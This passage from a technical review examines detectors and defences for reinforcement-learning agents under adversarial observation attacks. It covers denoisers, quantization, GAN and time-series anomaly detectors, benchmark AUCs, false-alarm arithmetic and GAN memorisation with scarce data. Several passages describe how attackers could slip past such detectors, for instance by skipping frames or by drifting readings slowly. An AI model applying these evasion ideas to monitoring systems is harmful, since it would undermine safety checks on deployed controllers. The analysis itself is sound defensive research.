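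Training the denoiser requires pairs of clean and attacked observations. Xiong and colleagues recorded normal operation and computed attacks on the recordings afterwards, so they could produce the data without making a robot fall. They used two attacks in training, one that pushes the policy away from the action it would otherwise take and one that lowers its estimate of future reward. In testing, they added two others, one generated by a learned attacker and one that plans a sequence of harmful actions.

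The agents controlled five simulated robots from sensor readings, using policies trained with PPO or TD3, another standard algorithm. Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with ATLA, which trains an agent and an attacker together. The table shows the results for the PPO policies. "Worst attack" means the lowest average return under any of the four attacks.

| Robot | Defended, no attack | Undefended, worst attack | Defended, worst attack | ATLA, worst attack |
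|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3201 | 217 | 2615 | 1761 |
| Walker2d | 3980 | −38 | 1393 | 1430 |
| HalfCheetah | 7634 | 274 | 3765 | 4617 |
| Ant | 5538 | −351 | 1042 | 3765 |
| Humanoid | 4429 | 396 | 1695 | 2719 |

The defence recovered much of the lost return, including under the two attacks absent from training. Its worst-case return was higher than ATLA's in five of ten tests, on four of the five robots with TD3 but only on Hopper with PPO. The TD3 policies also had higher returns than the PPO policies without an attack, so part of their lead over ATLA may come from the policies themselves.

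The main advantage over ATLA is in normal operation, where the defended agents kept 91–100% of their original return. The detectors wrongly flagged at most 5% of normal observations. These mistakes probably did little harm because the denoiser had also trained on normal observations and could output something close to the original. The same false-alarm rate would do much more harm in a system that stops at every alarm.

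Xiong and colleagues then tested attacks that took the detector and denoiser into account. The return fell by a further 28% in the worst case, but rose in many others, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always fall back on the old attack, so a well-optimised attack should not do worse than before. The increases therefore suggest that the new attacks were far from the strongest possible, and that stronger ones could lower the return by more than 28%.

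More recent work on repair has moved towards simpler changes to the input. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, proposed replacing observations with the nearest entries from a limited set of values. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), such transformations appear alongside autoencoder-style denoisers, with a bound that explains the aim of both:

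loss of value ≤ ζ · max ‖T(s) − T′(s̃)‖

Here s is the true observation, s̃ is the attacked one, T and T′ are the transformations used in training and in operation, and ζ is a constant. The bound assumes that the policy changes smoothly with its input. A denoiser is meant to make T′(s̃) equal s, while quantization applies the same coarse rounding to both s and s̃. If the agent rounds its readings to one decimal place, a true reading of 0.42 and an attacked reading of 0.44 both become 0.4.

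Quantization, or rounding the inputs, needs neither a detector nor a model of normal data. Luu, Kang and colleagues found that it protected simulated robots against several attacks, and they favoured it over the denoisers. They also noted that many repair methods designed for images do not transfer easily to short lists of sensor readings. However, rounding can amplify a tiny perturbation near a rounding boundary. For example, changing an input from 0.449 to 0.451 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, a change fifty times larger.

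## How well have GAN detectors worked on learned policies?

Only one study appears to have compared GAN detectors with alternatives on agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) used CoinRun, a game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can learn on a few and then face new ones. The detectors had to recognise screens from the new levels. Nobody tampered with the screens, so the experiment tested detection of out-of-distribution inputs, not attacks.

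### New levels in CoinRun

Sedlmeier and colleagues trained 40 agents with PPO, each on a different set of four levels for 2.5 million steps. They kept the eight agents whose return reached the game's maximum of 10. Each of these agents then played about 30,000 more steps on its own four levels and about 10,000 steps on new ones. The detectors were trained on about 20,000 screens from the familiar levels and tested on the remaining 10,000 mixed with the 10,000 from new levels.

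Two of the detectors were SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, which train a discriminator to separate real data from artificial outliers. An autoencoder scored each screen by how badly it reconstructed it. The fourth method used the policy's own entropy, a measure of how undecided the policy is:

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

With three actions, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.39, while three equal probabilities give 1.10, the maximum. Training should lower a policy's entropy in the situations it encounters, so high entropy may indicate an unfamiliar situation. Sedlmeier and colleagues computed the entropy from snapshots of each policy saved after the first and last of 150 training updates.

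| Detector | Median AUC | Lowest of 8 runs | Highest of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, first update | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Entropy, final policy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Entropy from the early snapshot had the highest AUC in seven of the eight runs, ranging from 0.7056 to 0.7844. In the other run its AUC was 0.6858, and MO-GAAL did best with 0.7853, the highest AUC in the experiment.

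The GAN detectors were erratic, with SO-GAAL close to chance in two of the eight runs and MO-GAAL in one. SO-GAAL beat the autoencoder in only four runs, although its median looks clearly better. MO-GAAL beat the autoencoder in six. The mean AUC was 0.65 for both GAN methods and 0.63 for the autoencoder, a negligible difference with so few runs.

The test may understate the GANs' accuracy. All three fitted detectors used a software library's default settings, and SO-GAAL's accuracy depends heavily on when its training stops. A CoinRun screen contains 12,288 numbers, more than twice the number of columns in the widest table on which Liu and colleagues had tested the two GANs.

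The success of the early snapshot is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the method. After a single update, a policy has had little chance to form firm preferences, whereas the final policy should fit the theory best and had the lowest median. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the screen and later concentrates on those that help it earn reward. To use the early snapshot, a user would have to store it, run it alongside the final policy and know beforehand that it detects better.

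Entropy might also miss attacks. Targeted attacks such as advRL-GAN push the victim towards one particular action, and a victim that assigns 99% probability to the wrong action has very low entropy. The early snapshot might react differently to the altered screen, but the experiment included no altered screens.

An agent may play some new levels well, so how well a detector recognises new levels may differ from how well it predicts failure. The AUCs measure only how well it recognises new levels, and Sedlmeier and colleagues don't report how their agents performed on them.

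### Checking a vehicle's steering commands

Wang and colleagues' class-conditional GAN needs distinct classes, so it cannot check a continuous action such as a steering command. In *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018) built a GAN to check continuous actions and used it to monitor a small ground vehicle.

Their monitor, CFAM (controller-focused anomaly monitor), is an energy-based GAN. Instead of a probability, its discriminator outputs an "energy", which should be low when a steering command u suits the camera image x. The energy is the squared difference between u and the command that the discriminator predicts from the image. Training minimises two losses:

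L_D = D(u, x) + max(0, m − D(G(z), x))

L_G = D(G(z), x)

The first loss lowers the energy of the human driver's commands and raises the energy of generated commands up to a margin m. The second trains the generator to produce low-energy commands, so the discriminator learns from increasingly plausible mistakes.

In operation, CFAM tries evenly spaced commands on the current image and finds the one with the lowest energy. It raises an alarm if the controller's command is too far from that one. For example, if the energy is lowest at 0.02 and the controller outputs −0.20, the deviation is 0.22, which would exceed a threshold of 0.1.

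The GAN may contribute little to this check. If the discriminator's prediction depends only on the image, as the description suggests, that prediction is the command with the lowest energy, and CFAM is comparing the controller with a second network that has learned to steer. Ordinary supervised training could produce such a network, but Patel and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

They trained CFAM on recordings of a person driving the vehicle along a corridor with changing light and obstacles, and separately on a public data set of road driving. To create anomalies, a person overrode the controller and steered the vehicle into a wall by turning right too late or left too early. CFAM received these commands as though the controller had issued them. In the published examples, the deviation was small during normal driving and large shortly before the crashes.

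The paper reports only these examples and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so how often CFAM would miss a bad command or interrupt a good one is unknown. The controller was an end-to-end learned system, and the paper describes no reinforcement learning. The experiment included no altered images. An attack on the camera would reach both the controller and CFAM, and if an altered image made both predict a left turn, CFAM would raise no alarm.

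Patel and colleagues added a second monitor that checks the vehicle's response. It predicts the next camera image for each of 15 possible steering commands, finds the prediction closest to the real image, and compares that prediction's command with the one the controller gave. If the controller steers right but the next image looks like the result of going straight, the road may be slippery or the steering broken. A discriminator helps train the image predictor, partly to reduce blur, but is not used in the final check. For this monitor too, the paper shows only examples.

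### A battery controller with a conditional GAN

Vatanparvar and Al Faruque do give a detection rate in *Self-Secured Control with Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used a conditional GAN to protect an electric car's battery management system, which decides how much power to draw from each cell. They simulated a Nissan Leaf's battery and its sensors on standard driving cycles.

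The GAN works on six-second windows of voltage, current and power readings, taken once a second. Both networks receive the first four seconds as context. The generator produces the last two seconds, and the discriminator scores how realistic the last two seconds it receives are. A low score triggers an alarm, and the generator's prediction then replaces the suspicious readings.

Vatanparvar and Al Faruque trained the networks on 10,000 samples, or less than three hours of driving at one sample a second. They tested one attack that replaced sensor readings with random values 20% of the time and another that swapped a battery cell for a worse one. The discriminator detected 83% of the attacks, while a generator trained on its own detected at most 65%. The predicted readings were off by 21% on average, compared with 29% for the generator trained on its own.

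This is some evidence for the GAN, but the 83% seems to refer mainly to the random values. The paper calls the swapped cell much harder to detect and gives no separate rate for it. Random values are also a crude attack, and a simple limit on how much a reading can change in one second might catch many of them. The paper does not test such a limit.

Vatanparvar and Al Faruque also don't report a false-alarm rate. They set the threshold at the lowest score seen during training, which guarantees no false alarms on the training data but gives little indication of how many there would be in new driving conditions. The GAN also keeps learning from readings it classifies as normal. This would help it adapt as the battery ages, but an attacker who changed the readings slowly enough might train it to accept them.

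The experiment does not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning either. The paper mentions reinforcement learning only as one possible way to distribute power among cells. Studies of GANs that monitor controllers are rare. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (2021), a systematic review, found only two studies that looked for abnormal decisions by a controller.

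### Simpler detectors that check the action

Research on detectors for reinforcement learning has mostly gone in other directions. One method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation x lies from the normal average μ:

M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two sensor readings both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1, the score is about 1.05. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

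The class-conditional version groups the normal observations by the action the policy chose and models each group separately. Like Wang and colleagues' GAN, it takes the decision into account, but it needs only averages and covariances. The first tests used Atari games with random noise, adversarial attacks and out-of-distribution screens. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) extended the tests to control tasks and autonomous driving and reported that the method was effective there too. It also added a version less sensitive to outliers in the training data, and another that uses conformal inference, which sets thresholds without assuming that the data follow a bell curve.

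### Faults that build up over time

A detector that looks at one step at a time may miss a fault that is small at every step but persists. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes the same error in successive images. For each number in the observation, their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values and computes statistics such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by repeatedly splitting the data at random and counting the splits needed to isolate each point. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits.

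A variant called DEXTER+C adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is DEXTER's current score and Ā is its average on normal data. If the normal average is 0.40 and a fault raises the score to a steady 0.45, no single score looks unusual, but S grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 0.8 on the 17th step. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would cross it.

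Their agents always received noisy observations. At a random moment the noise changed from independent errors to errors that depended on earlier ones, while its size stayed the same. In 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations, DEXTER had a higher AUC than its competitors. One competitor was PEDM, a 2023 detector that uses several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and scores the prediction error. On a pole-balancing task with strong noise, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after about 15 steps. A version of PEDM that also accumulated its scores took 199 steps, nearly the whole episode.

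The ranking reversed when faults were sudden and severe. After a severe disturbance of the agent's actions in the same task, PEDM reached an AUC of 0.98 and DEXTER only 0.55.

### Recent benchmarks contain no GAN

The two most recent comparisons are both by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew. *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The detectors were trained on 30 normal episodes and then tested on nine kinds of fault, including noisy or delayed sensors, a stuck engine and gradual changes in how the craft moves. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) compared 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each task. Its main results cover the four kinds of fault that the researchers could apply in a controlled way to every task.

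Neither DEXTER's tests nor an earlier benchmark included a GAN. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), the earlier of the two, compared three ways of measuring a model's uncertainty and found that ensembles of networks did best.

The 2026 studies also corrected a flaw in how researchers often measure detection. A detector's score may drift upwards during an ordinary episode, for example because the final steps are harder to predict. Comparing scores before and after a fault in the same episode then makes the drift look like a response to the fault. Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the score at the same step of a matching episode without the fault, which lowered one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. Nasvytis and colleagues had compared scores within episodes, but DEXTER showed no significant drift in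 the November study, so drift probably does not explain its good results.

The table gives the AUCs from both studies for six detectors. The last column shows the November false-alarm rates at thresholds that catch 95% of the abnormal steps. The two AUC columns are not directly comparable because the tasks and faults differ.

| Detector | AUC, July | AUC, November | False alarms at 95% detection |
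|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | not tested | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 | 22.0% |
| DEXTER | not tested | 0.905 | 20.6% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.898 | 22.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.861 | 32.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.827 | 38.5% |

(The Mahalanobis detector here did not group observations by action, so the results say little about the class-conditional version.)

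ACTI, the new method in the November study, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI takes the difference between the log-probabilities the two networks assign to the observed states, compares it with the normal difference at that step of an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

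Removing the backward network left the AUC about the same and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps, however, raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity. The GAN studies lack this kind of control. Training CFAM's network without a generator, for instance, would have shown whether the adversarial training improved it.

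The autoencoder allows an indirect comparison with GANs because it did about as well as SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL on CoinRun. In the later studies it came fifth of eight and eleventh of 15, so a GAN that scores single observations might also have finished well behind the leaders. The evidence is weak because CoinRun uses colour images and most of the later tasks use short lists of sensor readings. The only image-based task in the November study was a miniature version of Breakout, where ACTI had its lowest AUC, 0.909, and the autoencoder scored 0.788.

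Most of the leading detectors examine how observations change from step to step, often together with the agent's action, whereas SO-GAAL, MO-GAAL and the autoencoder examine each observation alone. A GAN could also model these changes, as the battery controller's GAN does, but nobody seems to have compared such a GAN with PEDM or ACTI.

Every detector performed poorly on some faults. The best AUC for delayed observations in July was 0.697, because a reading from a few steps earlier still looks normal on its own. For a fault that affected the spacecraft only when it fired its main engine, the best AUC was 0.636. These were all faults, not attacks designed to mislead a policy. An attacker can choose the smallest change that works, so detection rates for attacks could be much lower.

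### From scores to alarms

A 1% false-alarm rate was already high for the Pong detector at ten decisions a second. At 60 decisions a second, it means 36 false alarms a minute.

When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If an attacker alters one frame in 10,000, and the detector catches 95% of altered frames but also flags 1% of clean ones, a million frames produce 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of the alarms are real.

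None of the detectors in the table performs nearly as well as this imaginary one. At ACTI's measured false-alarm rate of 12.8%, there would be about 460 false alarms a minute, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. These figures are still optimistic, because setting the threshold to catch exactly 95% of abnormal steps requires examples of the abnormality.

A detector's AUC does not determine how well it performs at a low false-alarm rate. If normal and abnormal scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with SO-GAAL's median AUC of 0.69 would catch only about 5% of abnormal screens at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But real scores may not follow such curves. In one CoinRun run, the autoencoder caught more than 40% of the new screens with no false alarms, although its AUC was only 0.695. Presumably, some of the new levels looked very different from the familiar ones and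 the rest looked nearly the same.

These calculations treat every frame separately, which is too pessimistic for a lasting fault such as a broken sensor. The detector needs to detect the fault only once, and it can wait for more evidence. Suppose it raises an alarm only after flagging three frames in a row. If false flags were independent, a rate of 1% per frame would produce about one false alarm every 4.6 hours. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that wrongly flags one will often flag the next.

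Waiting also slows detection. In the November study, DEXTER+C took 132 steps on average to react, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER and 11 for ACTI. At 60 decisions a second, 132 steps is 2.2 seconds, long enough to lose a point in Pong or crash a car. DEXTER's median computing time was also too long for this speed, at 18 milliseconds per step when the agent has less than 17 milliseconds for each decision. ACTI needed less than two microseconds.

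A detector that waits for several suspicious frames in a row can also miss an attacker who needs to alter only a few. Lin and colleagues' timed attack did its full damage by altering about a quarter of the frames, and an attacker who knew the three-frame rule could avoid detection by leaving every third frame unaltered.

If one frame in 10,000 is altered, as in the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one normal frame in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be real. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of normal data. The CoinRun test had about 10,000 normal screens per agent, on which a detector with that rate would be expected to raise about one false alarm.

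## What goes wrong when training data are scarce?

A defender needs normal data to train the GAN and fresh recordings of normal behavior to set the alarm threshold. An attacker needs a different kind of data. No study appears to have varied the amount of training data for a GAN that attacks or protects a learned policy. The best evidence comes from image generation, where researchers have trained the same GAN on smaller and smaller sets of pictures, so applying these results to agents is partly inference.

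### How a discriminator memorises its data

A discriminator is supposed to learn what real images have in common. If it has only a few to learn from, it can memorise them instead. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports this with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. When trained on 10% or 20% of them, the discriminator reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, but its accuracy on held-out images fell below 30%.

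The generator then gets no useful guidance. It may draw a realistic new truck, but the discriminator rejects it because it isn't in the training set.

In an extreme case, the generator gets hardly any gradient. *An Advanced Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Limited Data* (2025) describes a conventional GAN whose discriminator loss quickly fell below 0.02. If real and generated samples contribute equally to that loss, the discriminator gives generated samples a probability of about 0.01 of being real. Under the original GAN objective, the gradient at the discriminator's last layer is proportional to this probability, so it is about 50 times weaker than at 0.5.

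Having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) keeps the gradient strong, but the gradient can still point in a useless direction. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) used this loss in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, and training on small datasets still broke down. Their discriminator came to rely on a handful of features, and the generator could produce nonsense as long as it got those features right.

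Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image-generating GAN, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Training began the same way for every subset, but the images later started to get worse, and did so earlier with less data. Around that point, the discriminator's outputs for real training images and generated images stopped overlapping, while its outputs for held-out real images became increasingly like those for generated ones.

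This would be a serious problem for a detector that uses the discriminator's output, because every new normal screen is a held-out real image. Zhao, Liu and colleagues' figure of under 30% probably refers to real images, since it is so far below chance. If so, a detector that flagged every image the discriminator classified as fake would wrongly flag more than 70% of new normal screens. If the detector's threshold were based on the scores of the training images, as in Vatanparvar and Al Faruque's battery monitor, the problem would not appear until the detector was in use.

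Detectors that rebuild the observation would also work less well, because a generator that has learned little, or has memorized its training screens, will rebuild new normal screens badly.

An attack such as advRL-GAN is less exposed to this problem, because the game supplies new clean screens throughout the 800,000 training steps, so the discriminator has little chance to memorise them. An attacker with only a short, fixed recording of the victim's observations would face the same problem as the defender.

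### What an ideal discriminator learns from a finite sample

Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, worked out the ideal Wasserstein critic for a finite list of training samples x₁, …, x_N. Wherever the generator produces samples, the critic's score is

D*(x) = maxᵢ (D*(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖)

The discriminator's score falls with distance from the training samples. This helps explain why discriminators can detect anomalies in practice, even though the standard theory, which assumes unlimited data, suggests they should do it badly.

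The formula also shows why gaps in the data cause false alarms. Suppose Pong screens differ only in the height of the ball, and the training data contain heights of 10, 20 and 60, each with a score of 0. A normal screen with the ball at 40 is 20 away from the nearest training sample, so it scores −20. An altered screen with the ball at 65 is only 5 away, so it scores −5 and appears more normal than the unaltered screen.

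A less flexible discriminator might bridge such gaps, but it could also miss real differences. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) describes this trade-off as an established theoretical result. Experimental results are mixed on whether a smaller network helps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues improved a GAN trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 by cutting its width to a quarter. But Karras and colleagues found that shrinking the discriminator generally made the images worse and did not prevent memorisation.

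### The 2020 experiments with augmentation

The usual remedy for memorisation is augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as images shifted sideways, recoloured or partly blanked out. In a GAN, however, the generator may learn to reproduce the alterations.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of augmenting images on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better, and their GAN scored 9.59 without augmentation.

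Altering only the real images raised the FID to 49.38, because the generator copied the blanked squares and strange colours. Altering both real and generated images, but only while training the discriminator, raised it to 126.96. The discriminator classified altered images with more than 90% accuracy but recognised fewer than 10% of the unaltered generated images, which were the ones the generator had to learn from. The paper's own method, DiffAugment, also alters the generated images while training the generator and passes the gradient back through the alteration, which lowered the FID to 8.59.

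Karras and colleagues developed a similar method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which adjusts the amount of alteration during training. It applies each alteration with probability p and estimates memorisation by

r = E[sign(D(x))]

where x is a training image and D(x) is the discriminator's raw score, positive for "real". A value of 0.6 means that 80% of training images get a positive score. If r rises above 0.6, the algorithm increases p, and if r falls below 0.6, it reduces p.

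Some images must stay unaltered. If every face were rotated by a random number of quarter turns, the generator could not learn which way up faces belong. Leaving some faces unrotated makes upright faces the most common, so the generator can match the data only by producing upright faces.

The table gives the FID for different numbers of training images, as reported by Zhao, Liu and colleagues.

| Training images | Faces, StyleGAN2 | Faces, DiffAugment | Faces, ADA | Cats, StyleGAN2 | Cats, DiffAugment |
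|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 5.46 | 10.12 | 9.68 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 7.86 | 8.13 | 17.93 | 12.07 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.45 | 10.96 | 34.69 | 16.11 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 25.66 | 21.29 | 182.85 | 42.26 |

Training on 1,000 faces with DiffAugment gave about the same FID as training on 5,000 without it. But no method made 1,000 images as good as 10,000, and Karras and colleagues write that augmentation is no substitute for real data. When they trained on 140,000 faces, counting mirror images, every kind of augmentation they tested made the results worse.

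Augmentation may also weaken detectors, a drawback that these studies had no reason to test. A discriminator trained on shifted images may accept a shifted image as normal, even if a loose camera caused the shift. Some alterations also make no sense for a particular agent. For example, mirroring a Pong screen from left to right puts the agent's paddle on the wrong side. A defender should probably use only alterations that could occur in normal operation.

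### Small datasets since 2020

In *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) tested StyleGAN2 on even smaller datasets. With 119 faces, ADA reduced the FID from 207.9 to 37.7. With 120 pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and streets, it reduced the FID only from 274.1 to 234.0, and the generator produced little more than coloured patches.

De Mitri and colleagues suggest that faces are easier because their layout is simpler. By the same reasoning, Pong frames, which have a fixed background and few moving objects, might require less training data than images from a robot's camera.

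Augmentation sometimes did harm. With another GAN, BigGAN, DiffAugment raised the FID for the 119 faces from 279.0 to 390.6.

Even the good score of 37.7 is misleading, because the generated faces showed visible mode collapse. FID is a poor guide with so little data. Karras and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 training faces, a generator that copied them would get the same FID as theirs did with ADA. A low FID on a small dataset therefore can't rule out memorisation.

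Newer GANs can learn from a few thousand images, but only after careful tuning. In *Beyond Data Scarcity*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained R3GAN, which was designed to be more stable than earlier GANs, on about 3,600 images of human embryos. When they used settings intended for a large collection of faces, the discriminator memorised the images within the first 20% of training, and the FID (lower is better) stayed around 259.

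R3GAN penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output. In the original settings, the penalty started strong and weakened quickly. Pan and colleagues started with a weak penalty and strengthened it, changed the other settings more slowly and trained for longer. This reduced the FID to 36, but it took at least a dozen training runs, and they used the FID to judge whether each change had helped. A defender who tunes a detector without examples of attacks has no comparable measure of how well it detects them.

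*Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026), a paper on radar images, still calls memorisation a central challenge for GANs with limited data.

### What mode collapse does to attacks and detectors

A generator can miss part of its training data even when data are plentiful, but it is especially likely to miss states with only a few examples. An attacker whose generator has this problem, called mode collapse, has only a few kinds of attack, which a defender may learn to recognise. A tester with the same problem finds the same failure repeatedly, as BBGAN did after training on only 100 failing settings.

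In a detector that rebuilds observations, mode collapse causes false alarms on rare but normal states. De Mitri and colleagues describe earlier work that found GANs tend to leave out whole kinds of objects rather than draw them badly. Generators trained on pictures of churches, for example, left out people and fences. If a driving agent's GAN never draws pedestrians, the detector may raise an alarm whenever one appears.

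A generator that misses some normal screens also distorts the discriminator's output. Suppose the generator covers only half of the normal screens and produces those twice as often as it should. In that half, the ideal discriminator outputs p/(p + 2p) = 1/3, where p is the density of real data. In the missing half it outputs 1, because every sample there is real. The screens that the generator produces most often therefore look the most suspicious, as happened with SO-GAAL. The discriminator also has no generated samples to learn a boundary from in the missing half, so it may accept altered screens there.

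### Using several generators

Adiban, Siniscalchi and Salvi (2023), in *A step-by-step training method for multi generator GANs*, tried to prevent mode collapse with STEP-GAN, which trains n generators against one discriminator. The discriminator has n + 1 outputs, one for real data and one for each generator, and has to identify which generator produced a sample. This is easier when the generators produce different samples, so training pushes them towards different parts of the data.

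STEP-GAN also keeps the generators from becoming too good. They stop learning whenever the discriminator's accuracy on either normal or generated samples falls below a set level, usually 90%. As a result, the generated data spread slightly beyond the normal data, and the discriminator learns a boundary around the normal data.

In a test on artificial data with five separate peaks, STEP-GAN covered all five using four generators, while MG-OCAN, which also has four generators, covered only part of the range. Adiban and colleagues then used both methods to detect attacks on a power system and in network traffic. The table gives their accuracy.

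| Generators | Power system, STEP-GAN | Power system, MG-OCAN | Network traffic, STEP-GAN | Network traffic, MG-OCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 64.0% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 64.7% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 74.1% | 96.5% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 77.5% | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 97.4% | 82.6% | 96.6% | 90.6% |

(The figures for MG-OCAN with one generator are those of the original method, OCAN.)

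Two generators in STEP-GAN did better on the power system than 20 in MG-OCAN, so the training method matters more than the number of generators. The single-generator results there were worse than those of a detector that labeled every sample an attack, since about 71% of the samples were attacks.

The near-perfect accuracy is probably optimistic. Adiban and colleagues split the power-system data at random, so readings taken moments apart may have ended up in both the training and the test data. They also used labelled attacks to choose the settings. With ten generators, accuracy on the tuning data was 98.6% when the generators paused at 90%, but 75.0% when they paused at 60%. A defender with no examples of attacks could not have known which setting to choose.

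On seven other datasets, from fields including medicine and finance, STEP-GAN had an average AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.813 for a variational autoencoder and 0.746 for MO-GAAL. The article says that STEP-GAN learns only from normal data, but it also says that half of the anomalies in these datasets were used for training. If STEP-GAN learned from them, the result is weaker evidence that it can detect unfamiliar anomalies. None of the data came from a learned policy.

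Han and colleagues used an ensemble of three generators and three discriminators. Each training step updates one randomly chosen generator-discriminator pair, and the anomaly score is the average over all nine pairs. They tested the ensemble on four existing GAN detectors, including f-AnoGAN. On CIFAR-10, with one class as abnormal and the other nine as normal, it raised the average AUC from 0.611 to 0.685 for f-AnoGAN and from 0.731 to 0.868 for Skip-GANomaly, the best detector. On retinal scans, f-AnoGAN improved from 0.666 to 0.800.

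The gains were uneven. Skip-GANomaly's AUC rose from 0.448 to 0.998 when birds were the abnormal class but fell from 0.931 to 0.764 when frogs were. Han and colleagues took Skip-GANomaly's single-model results on CIFAR-10 from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to these changes.

They found signs that the ensemble reduced memorisation. A single discriminator represented training images and new normal images differently, while the ensemble represented them similarly. The ensemble took about three times as long to run as a single model. Averaging can cancel out mistakes that differ between networks, but all the networks learn from the same recordings, so none of them can learn a normal condition that the recordings leave out.

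### Why 10,000 frames may be worth only 100

A recording contains less information than its frame count suggests. At 60 frames a second, 10,000 frames last less than three minutes, and each looks almost the same as the one before.

The standard formula for the effective sample size makes this precise in a simple case. Take some measurement of each frame, such as its anomaly score, and suppose that its correlation between consecutive frames is ρ, between frames two steps apart ρ², and so on. The variance of the average over n frames is then larger than for independent frames by a factor of about

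1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The recording is therefore worth about

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent frames. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.98, this is 10,000 × 0.02/1.98, or about 101.

The formula applies to averages, so it does not give the number of frames a GAN needs. Real recordings also have correlations on several time scales. For instance, the ball's position changes within a second, while the light in a corridor may stay the same for hours.

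The CoinRun detectors had about 20,000 training screens, but these came from only four levels. Another 20,000 screens from the same levels would have shown little about what other levels look like. If storage is limited, keeping 100 frames from each of 100 varied episodes is better than keeping 10,000 consecutive ones.

Correlation between consecutive frames can also distort a test. If a random split puts one frame in the training data and the next in the test data, a discriminator that has memorised the first will probably recognise the second, and the test will then underestimate the false-alarm rate. To avoid this, a tester should put whole episodes, or preferably whole days or levels, in either the training data or the test data. In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds on separate clean episodes.

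### How much normal data a threshold needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent normal samples. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n samples without a false alarm give a 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of about 3/n.

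An agent that makes 60 decisions a second makes 216,000 an hour. To keep false alarms to one an hour, the detector can wrongly flag no more than one normal frame in 216,000. Confirming this rate with 95% confidence takes about 648,000 independent normal samples without a false alarm.

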